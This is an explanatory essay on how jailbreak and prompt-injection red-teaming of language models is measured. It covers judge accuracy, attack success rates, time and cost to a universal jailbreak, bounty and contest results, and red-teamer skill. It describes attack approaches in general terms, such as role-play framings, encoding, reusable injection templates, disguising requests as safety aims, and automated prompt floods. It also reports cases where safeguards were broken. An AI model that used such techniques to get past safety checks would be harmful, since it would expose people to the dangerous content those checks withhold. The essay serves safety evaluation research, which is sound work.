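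Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm rather than ordinary error. A model asked for fake news may write a story too absurd for anyone to believe, which fulfills the request but could hardly hurt anyone. The scoring threshold also affects the success rate. With one prompt, GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

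However, the eight judges disagreed about only 112 of the 1,040 replies to the weaker attack. All eight rejected 918 and accepted ten. All eight also gave the other attack, which alters the model's internals so that it stops refusing, a success rate at least 58 points higher. The human labels come from one person with one definition of harm, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a point of reference rather than the truth. Their results suggest that the choice of judge can decide a comparison between rates of 2% and 5% but not one between 5% and 90%.

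### How often judges are wrong

Estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on replies from four open-weight models under several attacks, using 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the target model. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found the same classifier right 88.3% of the time on a different labelled set. The best of its six judges reached 92.3% on one set and 95.2% on another.

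Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how the replies were chosen. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and kept the replies that judge had wrongly flagged. Some of the replies came from an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, which gives a judge many chances to err. Mu's second set contained no refusals either, and accuracy stayed high, so leaving out refusals can't be the whole explanation.

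Both figures describe the judge's accuracy only under particular conditions. For a study that samples a few replies per request, Mu's numbers are probably the better guide. For one that samples thousands and counts a goal as achieved at the first flag, it matters more how often a flag is correct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. In one case in that paper, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. That correction tends to understate success when a goal has several flagged replies, because only one of them needs to be harmful.

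Adding more judges may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Its judges were small specialised classifiers. The latest general models, such as those on Franco's panel, may make fewer of the same mistakes, but agreement among them doesn't establish that.

### How far the argument goes

Chouldechova and colleagues show that comparisons can fail, and in a few cases by how much, but not how much of a typical rate is due to the attackers. Their main case compares two methods on one model, so it can't show whether the order of models would change. Their experiments involve no human red-teamers. Their theory includes skill and pay among the conditions of attack, but they don't measure the effect of either. Evidence on whether such things matter much in practice has to come from other studies of people, instructions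 and budgets.

The limited evidence on whether the choice of judge changes the order of models is mixed. The order reversed between Andriushchenko's two judges. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, changing the judge reordered the attacks, but Vicuna-7B had the highest average success rate under all three judges.

The argument is also compatible with much of what defenders of the first view want. If the same attackers pursue the same goals against two models under the same conditions, the estimands are comparable, and only the validity of the measurement remains in doubt. OpenAI's experiment with paid workers did well on validity too. The two views differ on how to treat rates from different studies, where nobody has held the conditions fixed.

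Success rates measured under different conditions can sometimes still be compared, if the reader knows which way the difference pushes the rate. Suppose attackers achieve 50% of goals against one model with one attempt per goal, and 5% against another with 100 attempts per goal, with everything else equal. The second model is clearly the harder target, because its single-attempt rate can't be higher than 5%.

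The researchers' position has softened. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) held that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper gives conditions under which they can be compared. It also exempts red-teaming that aims only to find flaws. A single jailbreak that extracts dangerous instructions proves that the model can produce them, whoever found it and however many tries it took, and a developer can fix the flaw without estimating a success rate.

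Kaur agrees that a rate doesn't measure the model alone but objects to some readers' conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. How much a test can show depends on how differently the attackers would fare against a safe model and an unsafe one. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, so it is substantial evidence that the model is safe. If the team would break the safe model 85% of the time, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with the safe model. If it would break both equally often, failure is no evidence either way.

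A success rate alone therefore can't show how informative a test was. Kaur recommends that testers also run their attack on a reference model that they know is capable of the harm, to measure how often the attack elicits it. They also need an estimate, or at least an upper limit, of how often the attack succeeds against an acceptably safe model. According to Kaur, laboratories often build reference models capable of the harm but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

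## The view that only the strongest attacker and the cost of a break matter

Both views so far treat the rate as an average over attackers and disagree about what it estimates. Many people in computer security would say that the average is the wrong figure to use. If 999 of 1,000 attackers fail to get instructions for a weapon and one succeeds, the success rate is 0.1%, but one attacker has the instructions. That attacker can also post the method online for the other 999 to copy. A defender therefore needs to know how much time, expertise and money the break took.

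Defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on nearly any harmful request in some field, such as biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that people without scientific training can't check a model's answers and need help at many steps, so a technique that works on one question in five is of little use to them. In the paper's rough model, an attacker without a universal jailbreak gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and partial information at the rest. If partial information were useless, the attacker would complete a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10).

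OpenAI already reports something close to a worst case. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it ran attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted the model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if it withstood all n. But the number of attempts doesn't show how much work went into each one, and a specialist can spend a month preparing a single prompt.

### How other industries rate the cost of a break

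Laboratories use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to certify smart cards, firewalls and similar products. Under the standard, an evaluator who finds a way to break a product calculates a score called attack potential by adding up points for five things the attack required.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
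| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | The developer's most critical secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

A total below 10 counts as "basic", 14 to 19 as "moderate" and 25 or more as "beyond high". The product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works, however many harder ones fail.

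The scale is too coarse for most jailbreaks. A break that took one expert six hours, using public information and ordinary equipment, would score 6, all of it for expertise. A break that took the same expert ten minutes would also score 6, because any time up to a day adds nothing. If the expert had needed the developer's most critical secrets, the score would rise to 17.

Burglary ratings for safes measure time more finely. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its testers can't get through the door in 15 minutes with hand tools, drills and other common power tools. TL-30 means 30 minutes and a wider set of tools, and TRTL-30 adds cutting torches. Only the time testers spend working on the safe counts, not planning or rest. The European standard multiplies the minutes by a coefficient for each tool to give a single score in "resistance units".

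A TL-30 rating is understood to mean that skilled people with a known set of tools need more than half an hour to open the safe, not that it will stay shut. The owner can therefore arrange for a guard to come by within that time.

Every burglar has to spend the half hour it takes to break a safe, but a jailbreak that took weeks to find may take seconds to paste. Smart-card evaluators have a similar problem, so they score an attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it. Published figures for AI models mostly cover only finding a jailbreak.

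### Attackers who never succeed

Anyone who measures the time to a break has to decide how to count attackers who fail. Suppose five red-teamers attack a model. Three break it, after 2, 6 and 9 hours. One gives up after 4 hours, and one is still trying when the exercise ends at 10 hours. The average for the three who succeeded is 5.7 hours, but this leaves out the 14 hours the other two spent and makes the model look weaker than it is. Treating those two as if they had succeeded at 4 and 10 hours would also be wrong, because they would have needed longer, and how much longer is unknown.

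Statisticians call such observations censored, and they have standard methods for handling them from medical studies, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. At each break, the Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the chance that the model has lasted until then by the share of people still working who did not succeed. All five are working at 2 hours, when the first succeeds, so the estimated chance that the model lasts longer is 4/5. By 6 hours another has quit, leaving three, and the chance falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. At 9 hours two remain, and it falls to 27%. The median time to a break is therefore 9 hours, when the estimate first drops below half.

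The same curve gives the success rate at each time limit. The estimated rate is 47% at 6 hours and 73% at 9 hours. Two studies that give their attackers different amounts of time may therefore report different points on one curve.

If the chance of a break is the same in every hour, a simpler method is to divide the number of breaks by all the hours worked, including the unsuccessful ones. Here that gives 3 breaks in 31 hours, or about one every 10 hours. With no breaks in T hours, the same assumption gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/T breaks per hour.

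Both methods assume that people who stop would have done as well as those who carried on. Red-teamers who choose when to quit often quit because they are stuck, so the assumption fails and the model looks weaker than it is. Organisers can avoid this by having everyone work for the same length of time. Assuming a constant hourly chance of a break is an even stronger assumption, since some people may never break the model however long they try.

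### Thousands of hours on one system

The largest published effort of this kind is probably still the one Sharma and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They tested what they call constitutional classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. They trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

They recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

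The task was to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score on a checklist of key facts was at least half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got answered, and paid out $95,000 in total.

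None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

The researchers estimate from usage logs and a survey of participants that people spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate. For 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, the upper limit on the rate is about one per 1,570 hours. At the low end of the interval, it is one per 1,080 hours.

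This figure is impressive, but two things reduce its value. First, the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could hardly have released the system as it was. The researchers also trained improved classifiers that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the red-teamers didn't attack those. Second, the hours were spread over many people, at about 26 each if the 183 active participants did nearly all the work. A break that needs 200 hours of one person's accumulated experience would probably not appear in such an exercise.

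The count of zero can also be disputed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had deployed the system, which let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. They excluded the report because the classifiers had worked. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an attacker doesn't care which part of a system fails, so someone who takes the security view would have reason to count it.

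In February 2025 Anthropic put a later version of the system online as a public challenge, and within about a week one participant found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) covers a successor system, for which red-teamers had eight questions to answer and reported how long each jailbreak took them to develop. A time-to-break analysis needs those times, though people don't remember their own hours very reliably.

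### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a small team of experts, whereas Anthropic used a crowd. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), an expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, was probably describing the same comparison when he gave times of 10 minutes and 7 hours in his talk.

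The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the request, so a single figure for a model would leave out this variation. Davies says that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, because companies have concentrated on protecting a narrow set of dangerous subjects.

AISI's 2026 results are also measured in hours. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal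 jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

The figures of seven hours for one model and six for a later one measure different things, biology and hacking, so they don't show that progress has stopped. The testers' access may also have differed. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the rest one at a time.

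An outsider with the same skill would lack this inside knowledge and presumably need longer. The Common Criteria scale could add as many as 11 points for that knowledge, but would add none for the hours spent.

The team's tools also matter. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's testers, after a model had refused them, used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. A figure in expert hours leaves out the computing this takes and the time spent writing the algorithm. "Six hours" is therefore the time for people who already have the skills, the software and perhaps some of the developer's secrets. The minutes in a safe rating are a similar measure, but a safe rating also lists the tools.

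### The price in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, give the cost of a break in money. Working for FAR.AI, they collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and ways of encoding text. They combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks and built 500 more with expert guidance. In July 2026 they ran the candidates against four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

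| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower limit only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower limit only |

For the two models with no breaks, Timm and colleagues can put a lower limit on the cost of a break but no upper one, because there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind to find. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 0.3%. An attacker would therefore have to try more than 300 candidates on average to find a working one, compared with about 16 for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of a break varies more than a hundredfold between models.

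The prices apply to someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches it at random. The researchers also left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, although they describe such attacks as powerful. This may explain why they found nothing against GPT-5.6 Sol while AISI's experts reportedly broke GPT-5.6 in every round before its release, though OpenAI's fixes in between may also have contributed. The lower limit on cost holds only for people who attack as FAR.AI did.

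One result supports the first view, that a success rate mainly measures the model. Expert guidance greatly raised the success rates against Grok and Gemini, but it barely changed how the ten combinations of these two models and five fields ranked by success rate. The rank correlation between random search and expert guidance was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Both methods built their candidates from the same 67 building blocks, though, so some agreement was to be expected.

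A September 2026 test of prompt injection, rather than jailbreaking, points the other way. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that turns outside text into an image before the model sees it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. They paid about $20,000 for a total of 144 hours of work by seven expert red-teamers, hired through a specialist company. The experts attacked four models, with and without the defence, as the models carried out simulated banking tasks. They could see each model's replies and actions.

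The experts submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model, with or without the defence. That is 13% of submissions, or one success for every 22 minutes and $52. These averages don't give the price of breaking any particular model, because an attack that beat only the weakest model with no defence counts the same as one that beat the strongest model with the defence in place. Several of the 386 may also be variations on one idea.

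The researchers then pooled the experts' attacks with those from two automated methods and replayed all of them against six models. They counted a task as compromised if any attack in the pool worked, which approximates an attacker who knows every attack discovered so far. The table shows the results without the defence alongside those from seven fixed attacks.

| Model | Seven fixed attacks | Pooled attacks |
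|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looked about as safe as GPT-5.5 and much safer than GPT-5.4 mini against the fixed attacks, but it was the second weakest of the six models against the pooled attacks. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the fixed attacks covered 130 pairings of a task with an attack goal in four settings, while the pooled attacks covered at most 45, all in banking. Zhang and colleagues had also told Haiku to act without asking for clarification, because by default it often put off transactions that lacked details and no attack succeeded. But a jump from 1.5% to 97.6% is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone. The fixed-attack results could have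 badly misled someone choosing a model to withstand a determined attacker.

### The strongest attacker out of how many

Nobody can test the strongest attacker in the world. Testers find the strongest of the people they recruited, and that depends on how many they recruited. Suppose that each attacker independently has a 1% chance of breaking a model. The chance that at least one of n attackers does so is

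1 − 0.99^n

which is 9.6% for 10 attackers, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. This is the best-of-k formula with people in place of attempts. A company that hires 10 red-teamers will probably report that nobody broke its model, while one that hires 500 will almost certainly report a break, even if the two models are equally strong.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's exercise. If 1% of people like its 183 active participants could find a universal jailbreak in the time they spent, there would be a 16% chance that none of the 183 would find one. The 95% upper limit on that share is about 1.6%, or one person in 61. That is reassuring if a few dozen such people are likely to try, but much less so if thousands are.

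Reporting the fastest break instead of the success rate has the same problem, because the time to the first break depends on how many people attack. Suppose a break takes each attacker 40 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. If 10 people work in parallel, the first break comes after 4 hours on average, and if 100 do, it comes after 24 minutes. The total work before the first break averages 40 hours either way. Testers should therefore report everyone's hours, including those of the people who failed. Even total hours are hard to compare when skill varies, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

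Defenders of the security view can reply that testers should fix the attacker in advance, as Underwriters Laboratories does with its own staff and a set list of tools. AISI's comparison of two models comes fairly close to this. However, the result is then the time one team needs with one set of tools, which is an estimand of the kind Chouldechova and colleagues ask for. It differs from an ordinary success rate in that the testers have chosen an attacker near the top of the range. The standard also shifts as the team learns and its software improves. If a model released next year also takes seven hours, it may be harder to break than the earlier one.

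### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. For a failed attack, two numbers determine it. One is q₁, the chance that the attackers would break a model that is in fact unsafe, and the other is q₀, the chance that they would break one that is acceptably safe. In bits, the evidence from one failure is

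|log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

and each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, a failed attack provides 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10% after one failure and at about 1% after a second independent failure. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failed attack provides no evidence.

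A list of prompts written in advance does poorly by this measure when harm is rare. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 with a safer one that does so half as often. If testers send 520 prompts and see no harm, they gain only 0.38 bits. They would need about 4,400 prompts to match a single failure by the team with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. This supports the security view's preference for skilled attackers, but only if skill helps more against unsafe models than against safe ones.

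The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator therefore needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. Three failed campaigns by the discriminating team would be enough. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, each failure provides 0.58 bits, so the regulator would need twelve.

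These have to be separate campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person, or at least a different random starting point, and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to exaggerate their evidence by counting prompts as trials. By this standard, AISI's six hours count as one campaign, while the 183 people in Anthropic's exercise may count as close to 183 if they didn't share their methods.

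Finding q₁ and q₀ is difficult. Sharma and colleagues provide a partial check on q₁. They replayed a sample of the prompts from their exercise against a version of the model with no safety training, and only about 16% succeeded, compared with 0.5% against the model with both classifiers. They think the 16% is low because attackers had changed the meaning of their requests to get past the classifiers. Most of the prompts would have failed even against a model with no protection, so their failure against the classifiers is weak evidence that the classifiers work.

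A campaign is different, because people facing an unprotected model would soon notice that it answers direct requests, so their q₁ against it is close to 1. But the unsafe models that regulators worry about usually have good safeguards and a hidden flaw, and it is unknown how often 26 hours of work would expose such a flaw.

Kaur's formula also helps explain why the time to a break is more useful than a plain yes or no. AISI's team has broken every system it tested, so one more success with no time attached would hardly distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Suppose the team breaks weak models at a rate of one per hour and strong ones at a rate of one per 40 hours. A weak model then has a 1.8% chance of lasting four hours, and a strong one has a 90% chance. Four hours without a break would provide 5.6 bits of evidence that a model is strong, even if the team broke it the next day.

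## How much human red-teamers differ in skill

The more red-teamers differ in skill, the more it matters whom a company recruits. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker exercise is still some of the most direct evidence on how much they differ. Its models are now outdated, since the largest had 52 billion parameters and some had no safety training. But hundreds of people attacked the same set of models, which Anthropic assigned at random, so the results can be used to study the attackers as well as the models.

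### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The workers made 38,961 attacks on twelve chatbots (four types, each in three sizes), and about 50 people produced most of them. Making many attacks isn't the same as making good ones, so Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's effectiveness with a linear mixed model. A separate AI model scored every reply for harmlessness, and the lowest score in a conversation measured how well the attack had gone. The statistical model splits that score into parts:

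lowest score = effect of the chatbot + effect of the worker's intent + effect of the recruitment platform + the worker's own constant + random error

The intent term is there because workers who aim for more harmful replies may get them. Workers wrote a short plan before each attack, and the scoring model rated the plan too. Each worker's constant is what remains after accounting for the other terms. Zero is average, and a negative constant means the worker drew out more harmful replies than average.

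The method assumes that the constants follow a bell curve centred on zero. This pulls the estimates for people with few attacks towards the average, so one lucky attack doesn't make someone look like an expert. Suppose that scores vary from attack to attack with a standard deviation of 1, and that workers' true constants have a standard deviation of 0.5. A worker who scores one point below expectation on a single attack gets an estimated constant of −0.2, while a worker who averages one point below expectation over 100 attacks gets −0.96.

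The plot of these constants shows that only some workers were particularly effective. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in scores the constants explain. The harmlessness score also has no natural unit, so a company can't use the plot to estimate how many percentage points a good worker would add to a success rate.

The researchers used the same kind of model to check whether differences between workers had distorted the comparison between chatbots. The model gave each worker a constant, so that a few prolific or unusually skilled people couldn't make a chatbot look weak just by attacking it more often than others did. The main results held. Chatbots that generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful were the hardest to attack. Those trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, at least by the harmlessness score. Showing a plain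 language model examples of good behaviour made little difference.

This supports the view that a rate mainly measures the model, but only weakly, because random assignment should already have spread the good workers across the chatbots. The analysis also gives each worker one constant for all twelve chatbots, which assumes that someone who is better than average against one is better by the same amount against the rest. It therefore can't detect whether some workers are especially good against particular chatbots. Estimating a separate effect for each worker on each chatbot would have been hard, since the less active workers averaged fewer than 30 attacks each.

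The crowdworkers probably didn't cover the full range of skill. Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that asking one of the chatbots to play a malevolent character worked well, but no attacks of this kind appear in the crowdworkers' data.

### Self-ratings and pay

By their own ratings, workers succeeded in about 35% of attacks. To see whether others would agree, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

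κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as successes and all others as failures, and to 0.55 when the attacker's own rating was also left out. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, two of them would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 then means that they agree about 77% of the time and disagree on nearly a quarter of attacks. A worker who is generous in calling attacks successful could easily look more skilled than a strict one.

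The harmlessness score avoids that problem because one model scores everybody. But Anthropic trained that model on the workers' own choices between pairs of replies, so the most active workers probably had the most influence on how it scores everyone.

Pay also affected the quality of attacks. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers by the set of conversations, not by the hour, so they could earn more by working faster. Seventeen people from another platform, Upwork, earned $20 an hour. Some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. Ganguli and colleagues blame the incentive to complete more tasks. A poor average may therefore reflect haste as well as lack of ability, and the workers' constants measure only how well they attacked under this pay scheme.

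### Ninety-two people and one request

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies that compare jailbreak success by level of experience. It concluded that people often succeeded regardless of their expertise, which seems to contradict the Anthropic result.

The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They called the 46 people who answered 1 to 5 novices and the 46 who answered 6 to 10 experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked, stop when they liked, and collect a $15 gift card at the end. Human annotators scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

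The experts did better. More of them reached a score of 2 or 3, and they tended to have more successes overall, while some novices got only refusals. Yu and colleagues use "regardless" to mean that many novices succeeded too. They report no significance test for expertise, only one for help from ChatGPT, which made no clear difference.

In the session records, 39 of the 46 novices began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the experts, and the model refused every time. Most experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew. Many novices then came up with similar ways to disguise the request on their own, and theirs were more varied. One new kind presented the request as a way to keep people safe, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. Experience helped the experts avoid some early failures, but with unlimited attempts novices could often catch up.

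Some of this expertise was just familiarity with techniques circulating online. Role-play was missing from the crowdworkers' 39,000 attacks in 2022, but by the time of this study it was a standard trick that people could copy from a forum. A well-read novice may therefore know as much as an expert did a year earlier.

Yu and colleagues' measure of expertise is weak. A person who rated their own knowledge at 6 counted as an expert, and few chose 8 or above. People may also misjudge their knowledge, which would put some able people among the novices and some weak ones among the experts. Such errors usually make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is.

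The participants also had one of the easiest requests and one of the weaker models. When the researchers separately tried existing jailbreaks on three models with six kinds of harmful request, misinformation had the highest success rate under every type of jailbreak, and GPT-4 resisted much better than GPT-3.5. The study is good evidence that novices could jailbreak a chatbot of that period, but poor evidence that skill doesn't matter on a harder target.

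### Easy and hard targets

An obvious way to reconcile the two studies is that skill matters little on weak targets and more on hardened ones. Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern even if experts had the same advantage everywhere. Suppose that an expert's attempt is always three times as likely to work as a novice's, and that everyone makes 30 independent attempts:

| | Weak model | Stronger model |
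|---|---|---|
| Novice, one attempt | 10% | 1% |
| Expert, one attempt | 30% | 3% |
| Novice, at least one success in 30 | 96% | 26% |
| Expert, at least one success in 30 | over 99.9% | 60% |

After 30 attempts, the gap between novices and experts is 4 percentage points on the weak model and 34 on the stronger one. Testing only the weak model would therefore make expertise seem almost irrelevant. Yu and colleagues may have run into the same ceiling effect, because they allowed unlimited attempts and compared people's best scores.

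*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed ten days of attacks on eleven AI systems in a September 2025 contest organised by HackerOne and Hack The Box. Each task was to make a chatbot reveal protected information or misjudge a case. Of the 217 teams that solved at least one task, 213 solved the easiest and 74 solved the hardest, which needed several steps.

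The researchers report that 73 of the 124 teams with ten or more solves cracked the hardest task, compared with one of the other 93. That comparison is partly circular, because solving the hardest task adds to a team's total. Their figures allow a cleaner one. Since 72 teams solved all eleven tasks and 51 solved everything except the hardest, 123 teams solved all ten of the other tasks. Grouping teams by those ten tasks alone gives nearly the same result:

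| | Solved all ten other tasks | Solved fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 123 | 94 |
| Solved the easiest task | 123 (100%, by definition) | 90 (96%) |
| Solved the hardest task | 72 (59%) | 2 (2%) |

The gap between the two groups was small on the easiest task and almost total on the hardest. Time and persistence probably explain some of the difference, because half of the weaker group never started the hardest task. But only two of the 47 weaker teams that did start it solved it. The figures also leave out the 287 people who registered and solved nothing. Some of them may have tried and failed, in which case the easiest task was harder for real novices than the 96% figure suggests.

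In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of current commercial models, Timm and colleagues found that expert guidance usually raised success rates most where the safeguards were weakest. Compared with random combinations, it raised the share of candidates that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In percentage points, skill helped more against the model with weaker safeguards, contrary to the proposed reconciliation.

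The conflict largely disappears on the log-odds scale. Expert guidance multiplied the odds of success by about 50 against Grok and about 47 against Gemini, a difference well within chance. Neither method broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those results can't show whether expertise helps as much against them. Both methods could have failed even if expertise multiplied the odds by 50, provided that the starting rate was low enough.

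Differences in skill probably show up most on targets of middling difficulty, because nearly everyone can break a very weak model with enough attempts and almost no one can break a very strong one. The FAR.AI comparison is only indirect evidence for this, since it compared experts with random search rather than with human novices. The experts concentrated on a few effective tricks, while the random combinations often included useless or counterproductive ones that a sensible beginner might have dropped.

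### A few people behind many successes

Very effective individuals can matter even in a large crowd. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants attempted prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

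Among the successful attacks, the researchers found five groups of near-copies that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of these groups were each written by a single person. One person's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants discovered such templates. These two models might well have looked safer if a handful of people had not entered.

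Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They still attribute the differences between models mostly to the models themselves, because most models faced 130 to 160 different people and the success rate showed no clear relation to the number of people. But two groups of 150 people can differ a good deal in skill, especially if a few members account for much of the success. Participants could also switch freely between models, although they saw only anonymised names. Recalculating each model's rate without its most successful attackers would be a more convincing check.

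Replaying the attacks on other models gives better evidence that the models have a stable order of robustness. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus. Someone skilled enough to break the strongest model can therefore probably break the weak ones too, but success against a weak model is only weak evidence of how a person would do against a strong one.

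### Lived experience

For some harms, the relevant knowledge may be unrelated to computers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of Seoul's elite universities. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make commercial chatbots produce this stereotype. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful (63%), 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

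Many participants built their attacks on discrimination they had faced or witnessed, such as parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. Several believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such pointed questions, which may be true, but the study had no outsiders for comparison. The researchers also supplied templates for several kinds of attack, so the 63% doesn't measure the effect of lived experience alone. Experience didn't guarantee success, since one participant failed at every attempt.

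Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have been better attackers, or they may have judged the chatbot more strictly, since participants decided for themselves which replies were harmful.

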